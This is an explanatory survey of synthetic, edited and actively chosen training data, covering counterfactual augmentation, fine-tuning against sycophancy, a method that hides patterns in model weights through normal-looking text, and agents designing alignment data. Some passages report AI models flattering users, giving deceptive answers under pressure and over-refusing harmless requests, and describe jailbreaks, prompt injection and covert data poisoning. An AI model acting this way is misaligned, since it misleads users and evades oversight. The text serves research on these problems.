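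The causal method gave the best or nearly the best results overall, but it depends on correct assumptions about causes. When the researchers reversed the assumed causal directions in a test with coloured digits, where they knew the true causes, the method did about as badly as the worse of its two rivals. The deterministic method needs no such assumptions, and on MIMIC its age gaps were about as small as the causal method's. It may be the safer choice for a developer who is unsure what causes what and has plenty of labelled images.

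### Editing text to change the answer

Swapping "he" for "she" changes a feature that should not matter and keeps the label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) instead paid online workers to flip the label by changing only the features that do matter. In a review of a sports film, for example, one worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

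This editing removes shortcuts that nobody has listed. In the original reviews, "horror" was associated with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Editors had no reason to change these words, so after the editing each word appeared equally often with both labels and no longer helped predict the label.

A simple linear classifier trained on 3,400 original reviews classified 85.1% of original reviews correctly but only 54.3% of edited ones. When it was trained on 1,700 originals and their edited versions instead, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edited reviews. BERT, which had already been trained on much more text, depended less on such shortcuts. The same change in training data raised its accuracy on edited reviews from 86.1% to 95.1% and lowered its accuracy on originals from 90.2% to 88.5%.

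A model trained on edited reviews should do well on edited reviews, so its accuracy on other kinds of text is better evidence of robustness. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. Kaushik and colleagues used equal numbers of training examples in each comparison, so the gains did not come from more data.

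### When edits teach only the edited cue

The results were less encouraging for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that training on edited pairs of sentences helped no more than training on the same number of ordinary pairs, and sometimes made models less robust to difficult examples. Since workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one, the paper concluded that there was no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

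Joshi and He (2021) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a picture shows a woman with two children who are eating pizza. "The two children are eating" follows from this, and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction. The word "two" now appears once with each label, just as "horror" did in the film reviews, so the model learns to ignore it. But the number matters, and a model that ignores it may accept "the three children are eating". Editing removes shortcuts by making every unedited word uninformative, including relevant words that the editor happened to leave alone. Joshi and He proved for a simple linear model that if the edits cover too few of the relevant features, the result can be worse than with no edits.

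They also tested this with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They trained each model on 1,400 examples, either unedited or with only one kind of edit. The table shows percent accuracy on test examples with different kinds of edits.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Inserted words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Replaced words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |

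Each model did best on the kind of edit it was trained on and did worse than the unedited baseline on the other kinds. With the same number of examples, more varied edits improved accuracy on a different dataset.

Editors also take shortcuts. The easiest way to contradict a sentence is to add "not", so the edited data contained a stronger link between negation and contradiction than the original. On examples with a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Edited data helped on new text only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples, and stronger models benefited less. In one comparison, edited data raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

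Later researchers tried to make the edits more varied or better targeted. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model make larger and freer changes to film reviews, which in some settings worked better than people's minimal edits. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first searched the data for phrases that predict a label too well. In one large dataset, "nobody is" appeared in the second sentence of 1,784 pairs, all labelled as contradictions. A language model then rewrote the first sentence so that the label changed but the phrase stayed, and a panel of models had to approve each result unanimously.

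After training on these pairs mixed with an equal number of original examples, the model got both versions right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. However, the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs and targeted the same kind of phrase. The result is therefore good evidence that the method removes the shortcuts it targets, but little evidence that it removes others.

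The quality of automatic edits still varies. *Macro* (2026) found that edits from its method improved accuracy on two multilingual classification tasks, while those from a weaker method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), edits by language models generally made topic classification more robust but made English inference less robust. Such edits helped with inference in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili when the model trained on several languages together.

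### Which correlation is the misleading one?

All of these methods depend on a judgement that the training data cannot supply. If waterbirds are nearly always pictured on water, the data fit "waterbirds have webbed feet" and "waterbirds have water behind them" equally well. Basu and colleagues had to know that the background was the problem before they could decide which groups to balance. Kaushik and colleagues relied on their editors to know what makes a review positive, though the editors did not need a list of shortcuts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes a similar approach to models that score language models' answers. It generates some answers that differ in real quality and others that differ only in features that should not count, so a person or a model must first define quality.

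Tests can help to find correlations that may be misleading. The search for phrases by Román Jaimes produces a ranked list, and *AI alignment in medical imaging* describes a test that uses generated images to reveal whether a diagnostic model depends on a sensitive attribute. These tests show that a model uses a feature, or could use it, but not whether it should. A patient's age is a shortcut if a model relies on it instead of the appearance of the lungs, but it is useful evidence if older patients are more likely to be ill. Even the background of a bird photograph is informative for someone identifying birds in the wild. A correlation is misleading only if it will not hold where people will use the model, so the developer has to know something about that setting.

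Developers cannot balance every feature as a precaution. CelebA labels each face with 40 yes-or-no attributes, so making blond hair independent of every combination of the other 39 would require pictures for about 550 billion combinations, both with blond hair and without.

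## Training examples written to change one behaviour of a language model

Language models can be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong. Developers can reduce this by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, on text written for the purpose. The simplest methods generate this text from a template, and newer ones use a language model to write it.

### Separating a claim's truth from the user's opinion

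In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked Google's Flan-PaLM models whether they agreed with obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model disagreed almost every time. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed the sum, the models tended to agree instead.

To correct this, the researchers turned examples from 17 public collections of labelled text into true or false claims. For instance, a film review labelled as positive gives the true claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, and adding "not" makes the claim false. A template then added an invented professor of linguistics who agreed or disagreed with the claim, whether or not it was true. The correct answer depended only on the claim, so a model that simply followed the professor would no longer be right more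 often than chance. Adding waterbirds on land to a set of bird pictures works in a similar way, because it makes the background a less reliable clue to the type of bird.

A filter removed every claim that the model got wrong when no opinion was attached. If a model can't already judge a claim correctly, it has no way to predict the answer from the example, and it may learn to answer at random. The 62-billion-parameter model was almost perfect on the false sums after training on filtered data, but behaved erratically after training on unfiltered data.

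The fine-tuning took between 20 minutes and six hours, depending on the size of the model. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected the false sums whatever the user believed, although the new examples contained no mathematics. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and agreed with every false sum. On questions without a correct answer, such as political ones, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often.

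The same approach can also work on small models. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) applied it to a model with 3 billion parameters, using 800 true-or-false questions with and without a user's opinion. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 24% to 1%. The paper's own reinforcement learning method, which needs no correct answers, reached 4% but used about 80 times as much computation. However, the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so this was an easier test than the sums.

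### When the user is right

In these examples the user's opinion carries no information, but real users often know something about the question. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to answer A and 40% to B, and a user who is right 80% of the time on such questions prefers B. The odds of A should fall from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.375, a probability of 27%, so the model should switch to B, but a model that has learned to ignore opinions would stay with A.

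*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a test of this with 1,000 questions that a model had first answered wrongly. A hesitant user then suggested the correct answer. Models fine-tuned on data meant to reduce sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found that methods for reducing sycophancy often make a model worse at changing its answer when it is given good evidence, even when developers try to optimise for both goals. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the size of this trade-off in a test depends on how much the model may write before it answers, because a model that can write enough may find its own mistake when challenged. Developers should therefore test with replies as long as those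 users will get, and could add training examples in which the user gives good evidence and the model changes its answer.

### Using the model's own answers

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took the correct answers for their training examples from the model being trained. They asked it a question, saved its answer, and trained it to give the same answer when the question came with a user's wrong suggestion. This kind of consistency training reduced sycophancy without lowering the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Training on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave worse results for almost every model tested, probably because it taught the newer models to imitate a weaker one.

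The method assumes that the model behaves well when nobody is influencing it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested cases where this assumption fails. They gave open models various faults, then applied seven forms of consistency training. Depending on the form, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of the runs with sycophantic models. Their explanation is that training a model to answer consistently strengthens whatever it already does reliably and tends to remove faults that appear only under some wordings.

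### Training a generator for a chosen target

In all of these methods, people decided in advance what kind of text should help. The recommender method of Rastegarpanah and colleagues instead calculated how each invented rating should change, but it relied on changing ratings by small amounts, and words can't be adjusted that way. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) get round this with a method called Dataset Policy Gradient, which adjusts the model that writes the text.

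The method involves a generator, which is a language model that writes training texts, and a target model that trains on them. The developer also chooses a measure Φ, with higher values being better. Φ must vary smoothly with the target model's parameters.

One could let the generator write a whole dataset, train the target model on it, and use the resulting Φ as a reward. But a single number for tens of thousands of texts says nothing about which of them helped. Dataset Policy Gradient gives each text its own reward. It writes the training loss as a weighted sum,

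Σ wᵢ ℓ(xᵢ; θ),

where ℓ is the usual loss on text xᵢ and every weight wᵢ equals 1. The reward for the text is

rᵢ = ∂Φ(θ(w))/∂wᵢ, calculated at w = 1,

where θ(w) stands for the parameters that the target model has after training with those weights. The reward measures how much Φ would rise if the text counted slightly more. An influence function answers a similar question by assuming that training has reached a minimum, whereas this calculation works backwards through the training steps that the target model actually took.

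The generator has no control over the weights, but it does control which texts it writes. If it becomes 1% more likely to write a certain text, that text will on average make up 1% more of the data than before, which has much the same effect as raising its weight by 1%. A full round of the method runs as follows:

1. The generator writes several paraphrases of each Wikipedia article in a batch.
2. A fresh copy of the target model trains on them.
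3. The program measures Φ on the trained copy and calculates a reward for every paraphrase.
4. Training makes the generator more likely to write paraphrases whose reward was above the average for the same article, and less likely to write the others.

Suppose Φ is the prediction in the earlier one-number example. A point of value 40 would receive a larger reward than one of value 10, so the generator would learn to produce 40s, and then larger values unless its instructions or Φ discouraged them.

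Thrush and colleagues prove that this procedure approximates the ideal one, in which the generator would learn directly from the value of Φ for whole datasets. Under certain smoothness conditions, the difference between the two gradients is at most of the order of

η^(1/4)/√B + √(ηT),

where η is the target model's step size, B the number of texts per training step and T the number of steps. Using four times as many texts per step halves the first term, and a smaller step size reduces both.

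### Pictures hidden in a model's weights

The demonstrations used odd targets to test how precisely text can control a model. In the best known, the target model was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and Φ rewarded a pattern in a 21-by-21 patch of GPT-2's last layer of weights. Each weight that rose during training counted as one colour and each that fell as the other. After 200 rounds of 98,304 paraphrases each, ordinary training on the generator's texts turned the patch into a QR code that a phone could scan. The researchers ran this experiment only once because of its cost.

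They compared versions of the method on a smaller picture, the number 67 drawn in 42 weights. Only the version that calculated its rewards through all 96 of the target model's training steps got every weight right, and it needed a second attempt with different articles. The paraphrases still looked like ordinary encyclopedia text.

In another experiment, the generated texts slightly lowered the norm of GPT-2's last layer, which measures the overall size of that layer's weights. The remaining two experiments tested whether the generator would discover what to write. When Φ measured how well the target model predicted German, Spanish, French or Italian text, the generator began to translate its paraphrases into that language, although its instructions never mentioned translation. The generator also learned to produce a particular random string of 32 characters when Φ measured how well the target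 model predicted that string.

All of these successes depended on calculating the rewards with Adam, a common training algorithm. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If a batch of texts produces a gradient of 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, plain gradient descent moves the first a hundred times as far, while Adam can move both by similar amounts. A text's effect on Φ can therefore be quite different under the two algorithms.

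With plain gradient descent and a single step, the reward reduces to the product of two gradients, which is the simplified influence score without the Hessian. Generators trained on such rewards failed even when the target model was also trained with plain gradient descent, so a mismatch between the optimizers used for the reward and the target model can't fully explain the failure. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, so it doesn't cover the version that worked.

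The five targets did not include fairness, robustness or sycophancy. In principle, Φ could be based on the difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities, which varies smoothly. But the random string suggests that the generator will write whatever raises Φ, including text that is useless for any other purpose. Thrush and colleagues also note that an attacker could use the method to poison data. Reading a sample of the training texts would not be a reliable defence, because the paraphrases that drew the 67 looked normal.

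### Learning what instructions to give

In *OPTIMSYN*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use influence scores in a more limited way. They leave the model that writes the examples unchanged and train a smaller one to write its instructions, known as rubrics. For each source document, the smaller model proposes several rubrics, and a large model follows each one to write a question and answer. The smaller model's reward is the pair's estimated influence on the target model's performance on validation questions. Pairs that fail basic checks of format, substance and safety get a fixed penalty instead.

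The influence score compares the direction in which training on a pair would move the target model's parameters, accounting for the Adam optimizer, with the direction that would improve the model's answers to validation questions. Fan and colleagues found that this score predicted a dataset's value better than semantic similarity did. Synthetic texts could closely resemble the validation questions and still do little to improve the model.

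In a model with 8 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on history questions from 22.8% to 57.0%, compared with 52.8% for the best of nine existing datasets. The new data beat all nine datasets on three of six tests in the humanities and general reasoning. On the medical exam MedQA, the score rose from 51.5% to 58.8%, level with the best existing dataset. However, the rewards had been based on MedQA's official test questions, so this score is weak evidence of how the model would perform on new ones.

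The two methods suit different purposes. Fan and colleagues wanted to improve answers across a whole subject, and their checks and readable rubrics help keep the examples sensible. Dataset Policy Gradient can target a much narrower change and accounts for how texts interact during training, but it requires retraining the target model in every round.

### AI agents that design the data

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents carry out the whole design process. The agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including sycophancy, deception, social bias and made-up facts. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed training methods and saw how each one scored. Each method could use about 30 minutes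 of training on one GPU and no data written by a stronger model.

On each test, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model starts at 0.6 on a test where 1 is perfect, raising it to 0.8 scores one half. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests by multiplying them and taking the corresponding root, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on even one test.

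The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap with about 2,000 to 2,600 examples. A small model might correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but name Sydney when a user offers a tip for that answer. The agents first recorded the model's answers to plain questions, then trained it to give the same answers under pressure. They also planted pairs of statements for the model to continue, identical except that one was true and the other false. The model had to correct the false statement and continue the true one. Without the true versions, it might have learned to contradict every statement. Other examples included harmless formatting instructions after the question, so that the model would not learn to ignore everything that followed a question.

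Of the 1,601 proposed methods, 94% used templates or other rule-based examples, 88% used public datasets, and 74% used answers from the model being trained. Larger datasets usually scored no better. For all ten failures, the best methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen. They beat the ideas that 28 experienced researchers had proposed for seven of the failures, but the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

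To see how much of this success came from the data, Chen and colleagues repeated the search on sycophancy while limiting what the agents could use. The table shows the combined score and two of its three parts, as percentages of the gap closed.

| What the agents could use | Combined | Honest feedback | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, public data | 6.0 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, any allowed data | 4.5 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
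| The same, plus imitation of a frozen copy | 18.7 | 61.9 | 12.9 |
| Any method | 26.4 | 67.7 | 33.3 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the examples made the model's feedback much more honest but barely reduced how often it sided with whoever described a moral dilemma. Most of the remaining gain came from changing the training objective. In the third row, the model could also learn to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gave to every possible next word, which provide more information than a single written answer. Each row comes from one search on one small model, so the small difference between the first two rows is weak evidence that one method is better.

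Training data alone achieved more in a larger model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, allowing Sonnet only to create training data. Sonnet tried over 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some training relevant to these failures, so the new examples may have mainly reinforced what it had learned.

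### Narrow data with broad effects

A model may learn a more general lesson than the examples were meant to teach, as often happens with refusals. Irpan and colleagues also used consistency training against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety rules, such as by asking it to play a character who never refuses. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse disguised harmful requests just as it refused the plain versions. On one test, the share of successful attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also became substantially less willing to answer harmless questions that sounded dangerous, and answered only 75.5% of them. A variant that trained the model's internal activity instead of its answers answered 88.3%, but stopped far fewer attacks. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless questions with proper answers would solve the problem, though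 they did not test this.

Training examples can teach a model a bad habit even when every answer in them is correct. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning a small model on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the right solution. The model could produce the correct answers in the data either by checking the sum or by agreeing with the user, and it learned to confirm wrong solutions too. The paper's remedy was to include an instruction during training stating that the user was correct, and to leave it out afterwards. This reduced the sycophancy in most versions, presumably because the model learned to associate the constant agreement with the instruction. A developer who has noticed the problem can address its cause more directly by adding examples in which the user is wrong.

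The most worrying case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Africa and Mani produced it by fine-tuning models on harmful advice, such as risky financial tips, after which the models showed harmful tendencies on other subjects too. Developers of antidote data sometimes write examples of bad behaviour, for instance to train a model to recognise it, so they need to take care over which parts the model learns to imitate. Consistency training reduced emergent misalignment more often than not, and the two most successful forms did so in about three quarters of runs.

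In subliminal learning, a model that writes training data passes on some of its traits through hidden signals in the text, which checking the meaning of each example would not catch. Africa and Mani tried to include the effect in their experiments but dropped it because they could not reproduce it reliably across models and datasets. The hidden 67 shows that normal-looking text can carry a precise signal, but that generator had trained for many rounds to create it, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident. Using the target model's own answers, as most of the agents' methods did, avoids passing on another model's traits, though it can reinforce the ones the target model already has.

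### What to measure besides the target

A developer should test cases where the opposite behaviour is right, such as users with valid corrections and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Such tests mattered when Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers rejected the highest-scoring version, which reached 48.0, because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed all the checks scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the check on needless refusals.

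The target behaviour needs several different tests. When agents tried to improve a model's score on a single test of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in documents that a model reads), their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second test and widened it by 11.9% on a third.

Even several tests can overstate progress. In open-ended audits, another model invented new situations and graded deception from 1 (safest) to 10. The chosen method lowered the deception score only from 7.5 to 5.7, and a method from the middle of the agents' ranking did about as well, at 5.4. But for prompt injection, the chosen method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1.

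General abilities also need checking, with enough questions to detect a modest loss. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell after training for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet every chosen method passed the check. With 200 questions and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. The check rejected a model only if its whole margin of error lay below the original model's, which requires a drop of about 14 points. Detecting a drop of 3 points by the same rule would take about 4,300 questions. Asking the same questions before and after training and counting the answers that changed would usually take fewer questions.

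## How active learning differs: choosing real points to label

Active learning picks real examples to label from an unlabelled pool, whereas antidote methods generate new ones. Developers often have plenty of inputs but few labels. A clinic may hold 50,000 photographs of skin, for example, but have to pay a dermatologist to decide which ones show cancer. Active learning spends a limited labelling budget on the photographs that should improve the model most. Chhabra and colleagues list it beside antidote data as another way to improve a model through its training set.

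### The loop and its selection rules

Active learning works in rounds, as the lecture slides *Active Learning* describe. The developer trains a model on the examples labelled so far, uses it to score the unlabelled ones, and sends those with the highest scores to an oracle, the field's term for the person or system that supplies labels. The developer then adds the newly labelled examples to the training set and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

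Suppose the clinic can pay to label two of four photographs. In this invented example, the last two columns show the estimated fall in loss on a labelled validation set, in thousandths, if the clinic added the photograph to its training data with that column's label. An influence function can supply such estimates.

| Photograph | Estimated chance of cancer | Distance to nearest labelled photograph | Gain if the label is "cancer" | Gain if the label is "harmless" |
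|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.2 | +1.04 | −0.96 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.9 | +0.20 | −1.80 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.6 | +8.00 | −2.00 |

Uncertainty sampling selects the examples whose predictions are least certain, here A and B. The usual versions select examples by the lowest top probability, the smallest margin between the top two probabilities, or the highest entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are). These give the same ranking with two classes, but the rankings can differ with three. If the model gives one photograph probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the margin rule picks the first and the other two rules pick the second.

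If A and B were pictures of the same mole, the second label would teach the model little. Diversity rules avoid such duplicates by covering the range of inputs. One such rule, CoreSet, picks the photograph farthest from any labelled one, so it would start with C, even though the model is already fairly sure about C. A hybrid called BADGE selects examples that would probably change the model's parameters a lot, and in different directions from one another.

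The clinic could also choose by expected influence, but an example's influence depends on the label, which the clinic has not yet bought. Averaging over the model's own probabilities doesn't help, because for logistic regression the estimated gains cancel for every example. For D, the average gain is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0. The clinic can instead ignore the sign and average the size of the effect, which is 3.2 for D, 1.0 for A and B, and 0.4 for C. D then comes first, because its label would change the model most where the validation set shows that the model needs to improve.

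Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prediction Performance Through Influence Measure*, reverse the calculation: they give the unlabelled example its predicted label and estimate how much the model's loss on it would change if each training example were slightly different. If small changes to most training examples would noticeably affect that loss, the existing data don't firmly determine the prediction, so the example is worth labelling.

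Every selection rule is designed to pick unusual examples, so the clinic needs a separate, randomly drawn test set to measure the model's accuracy.

### Four ways to get a training example

The input of a new training example can be real or invented, and its label can come from an oracle or from the method itself. This gives four combinations.

| | An oracle supplies the label | The method assigns the label |
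|---|---|---|
| Real input | Active learning | Self-labelling |
| Invented input | Query synthesis | Antidote data |

Some methods fall between these categories. Kaushik and colleagues paid workers to edit film reviews, and the workers supplied both the new inputs and their labels, which is close to query synthesis. Carmon and colleagues used self-labelling when they had a classifier label half a million extra photographs for adversarial training.

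### Questions that people could not answer

In query synthesis, the learner constructs an input and asks for its label. This can require very few labels. For example, if a machine fails above an unknown temperature between 0 and 1 on some scale, a learner that always asks about the midpoint of the remaining range can locate the limit to within 0.001 in ten questions. A learner that chooses from a pool of real examples can do this only if some of them lie close to the limit.

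In 1991, the computer scientist Eric Baum published an algorithm that trains neural networks with such queries. Baum and Lang tested query learning on functions computed by randomly generated networks, which could label any input. On the larger problems, ordinary training got stuck at 90% accuracy on the training data after 150 hours of computing, and query learning did much better.

In 1992, Lang and Baum tried the algorithm on handwritten digits, with people providing the labels. To locate the boundary between digits, the algorithm typically used images like a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, which people could not label reliably. Ko (2016), in *Active Learning*, describes the images as artificial hybrids without recognisable symbols.

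Antidote methods label generated examples without asking a person, so the developer may not notice when an example is too ambiguous to label. A method could label a blur "5" and use it like any other training example. SMOTE reduces this risk by interpolating only between real records with the same label, but a point between two such records can still lie in an ambiguous region. Developers can check for this problem with little effort by asking people to label a sample of the generated examples without seeing the assigned labels.

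Query synthesis works better when the oracle is an instrument. Ko's example is a robot arm that learns where its hand will be for given joint angles. The arm can move to any position and measure the result. *Active Learning* mentions a "robot scientist" that studied yeast metabolism by choosing mixtures of chemicals to test. A strange mixture still gives a valid result, even if nobody could have predicted it.

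### Self-labelling: when the most useful label is false

Self-labelling usually uses the model's own prediction as the label. *Salutary Labeling with Zero Human Annotation* (Xiao and Liu, 2024) instead assigns whichever label should most improve the model, whether or not it is true. The method estimates the influence of each real, unlabelled example under every possible label, keeps the most helpful label, and adds the examples with the largest estimated gains to the training set.

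In the clinic's pool, the method would choose D and label it "cancer", although the model gives that only a 20% chance. This is no accident. For a logistic regression with two classes, the estimated gain equals

b × (1 − the model's probability for the assigned label),

where b depends on the photograph and the validation set. For D, b is 10 and the gain is 10 × 0.8 = 8. With b held fixed, the method therefore prefers the labels that the current model finds most surprising.

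Xiao and Liu tested the method with logistic regression on nine datasets. Each model started with 300 labelled examples and received ten more in each of ten rounds. The table shows percent accuracy on four of the datasets: eye images from a diabetes study, a bank's marketing calls, and two image collections.

| Method | Labels bought | Diabetes | Bank | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
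| Initial model | 0 | 56.4 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 77.8 |
| Random choice | 100 | 58.4 | 67.8 | 55.9 | 80.9 |
| Smallest margin | 100 | 65.3 | 73.8 | 57.0 | 83.7 |
| Salutary labelling | 0 | 71.3 | 78.1 | 58.3 | 86.7 |

Salutary labelling had the highest accuracy on all nine datasets. When Xiao and Liu used it to label up to half the pool, its accuracy on four datasets was 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the whole pool with the true labels. On the two image collections, its accuracy was more than three points lower.

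However, the method needs a validation set with true labels. For most of the datasets, this set was 20% of the data. MNIST contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits, so its validation set had 14,000 labelled images, compared with 300 for training. The margin rule did not use these labels. The results show that the method can transfer information from a validation set into a training set, but not that it can work without human labels. A developer with 14,000 labelled digits could instead train on most of them, which Xiao and Liu did not test.

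Salutary labelling is close to antidote data, as Xiao and Liu acknowledge, because it calculates part of each example, the label, for its effect on the model. Its inputs are realistic, but a false label on a real person's record may be more dangerous than an invented record, because somebody may later mistake the label for a fact. Developers who use this method should keep the assigned labels separate from the original data.

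### Choosing real examples for fairness

Active learning can also target a fairness gap. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Without Harm*, argue that narrowing a gap with a fixed dataset usually costs accuracy, while new data can improve both. Their method estimates what one training step on a new example would do to a measure on the validation set:

change ≈ −(step size) × (gradient of the loss on the new example) · (gradient of the measure).

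The method estimates how adding each example would change the validation loss and a smooth measure of unfairness. Among the examples that should make neither worse, it buys labels for those that should reduce unfairness most. It has to guess each label before buying it, and with a two-class logistic model the guess is the model's prediction. It then repeats the check with the true label and looks for replacements for any examples that fail, so the developer may pay for more labels than the model trains on.

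Unfairness in the table is the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The groups are men and women in CelebA, two age groups in the Adult census data, and two racial groups in the COMPAS criminal records. The CelebA task is to tell whether a face looks young. BALD chooses which points to label based on the model's uncertainty.

| Selection | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gap | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap |
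|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.3% | 0.158 | 76.5% | 0.209 | 68.9% | 0.305 |
| BALD | 77.6% | 0.165 | 76.7% | 0.203 | 68.8% | 0.313 |
| Influence on fairness | 76.3% | 0.104 | 76.6% | 0.214 | 69.0% | 0.299 |

The method narrowed the gap on CelebA by a third, though the result varied a lot across the three runs (a standard deviation of 0.059). On the two tables of personal records, it did no better than random choice by this measure. Pang and colleagues had balanced both tables by class and group beforehand, which may have left little to improve. They also took a model trained with randomly chosen additional examples and trained it further on the validation set, with a penalty for unfairness. On Adult, this reduced the gap to 0.161, lower than choosing new examples by influence did.

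Hasan and Pradhan (2024), in *Selective Data Expansion for Model Performance*, take a more elaborate approach called DataSift. It divides the pool into a few clusters of similar records and treats them like slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, it picks a cluster, takes the batch of records from it with the highest predicted influence on fairness, and retrains the model. It keeps the batch if the model becomes fairer, then updates the score of every cluster j by

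(improvement in fairness)/(1 + cluster j's base rate difference) + β × (improvement in accuracy)/(1 + distance to cluster j).

The base rate difference is the difference between the groups' shares of favourable labels within the cluster. Suppose a batch improves fairness by 0.03 and accuracy by 0.01, and β is 1. If the batch's own cluster has a base rate difference of 0.2, that cluster's reward is 0.03/1.2 + 0.01 = 0.035. For a cluster at distance 1 with a difference of 0.5, the reward is 0.03/1.5 + 0.01/2 = 0.025. The program also adds a bonus for clusters it has rarely tried, so that it doesn't settle on one too early.

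On six datasets, DataSift brought the gap in positive predictions below 0.01 after adding about 4% to 8% of the pool. Random choice and uncertainty sampling did not reach that level with 20% of the pool, and adding the whole pool did not reach it either. Because the pool was ten times the size of the training set, adding 4% to 8% of it would enlarge the training set by 40% to 80%. Hasan and Pradhan had selected the initial training data to produce a biased model, so there was a lot of bias to reduce.

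Choosing by influence alone worked less well. On census records from California, it closed the gap but cut accuracy by nearly 23%, because the most influential records came mostly from one group and repeated the same information. DataSift raised accuracy on these records from 70% to 77%. Adding records at random raised it to 78%, so DataSift's choice of records explains the gain in fairness but not the gain in accuracy, which came from having more data.

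Pang and colleagues' method needs group membership only for the validation set, which had 1,996 images for CelebA and 247 records for COMPAS, whereas cell balancing needs it for every training record. DataSift's score uses both the group and the label of every record in the pool, so it can't reduce the cost of labelling. It suits an organisation that already holds a large labelled archive and wants to train on part of it.

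### Can invented data add information?

Critics of synthetic data often argue that it can't tell a model anything new about the world. The argument has a precise form. Let W be the facts about the world that the developer wants to learn, D the real data and V the synthetic data. The mutual information I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, then satisfies

I(W; D and V) = I(W; D) + I(W; V given D).

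The last term is the information about the world that V adds to D. It is zero if the generator used only D and random numbers.

Suppose a bank has lent to ten seasonal workers and seven repaid. The bank estimates a repayment rate of 70%, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. A generator trained on these ten people can produce 1,000 more, of whom about 700 will repay. The estimate is still 70%, but the usual formula now gives a margin of less than 3 points, which is misleadingly small. Lending to 1,000 more real workers might show that the true rate is 50% or 85%.

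Randomly drawn real inputs also show which inputs are common, even without labels, and a learner that makes up its own inputs can't discover this. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a proof that, in a standard theory of learning, constructed queries can't reduce the number of examples a learner needs.

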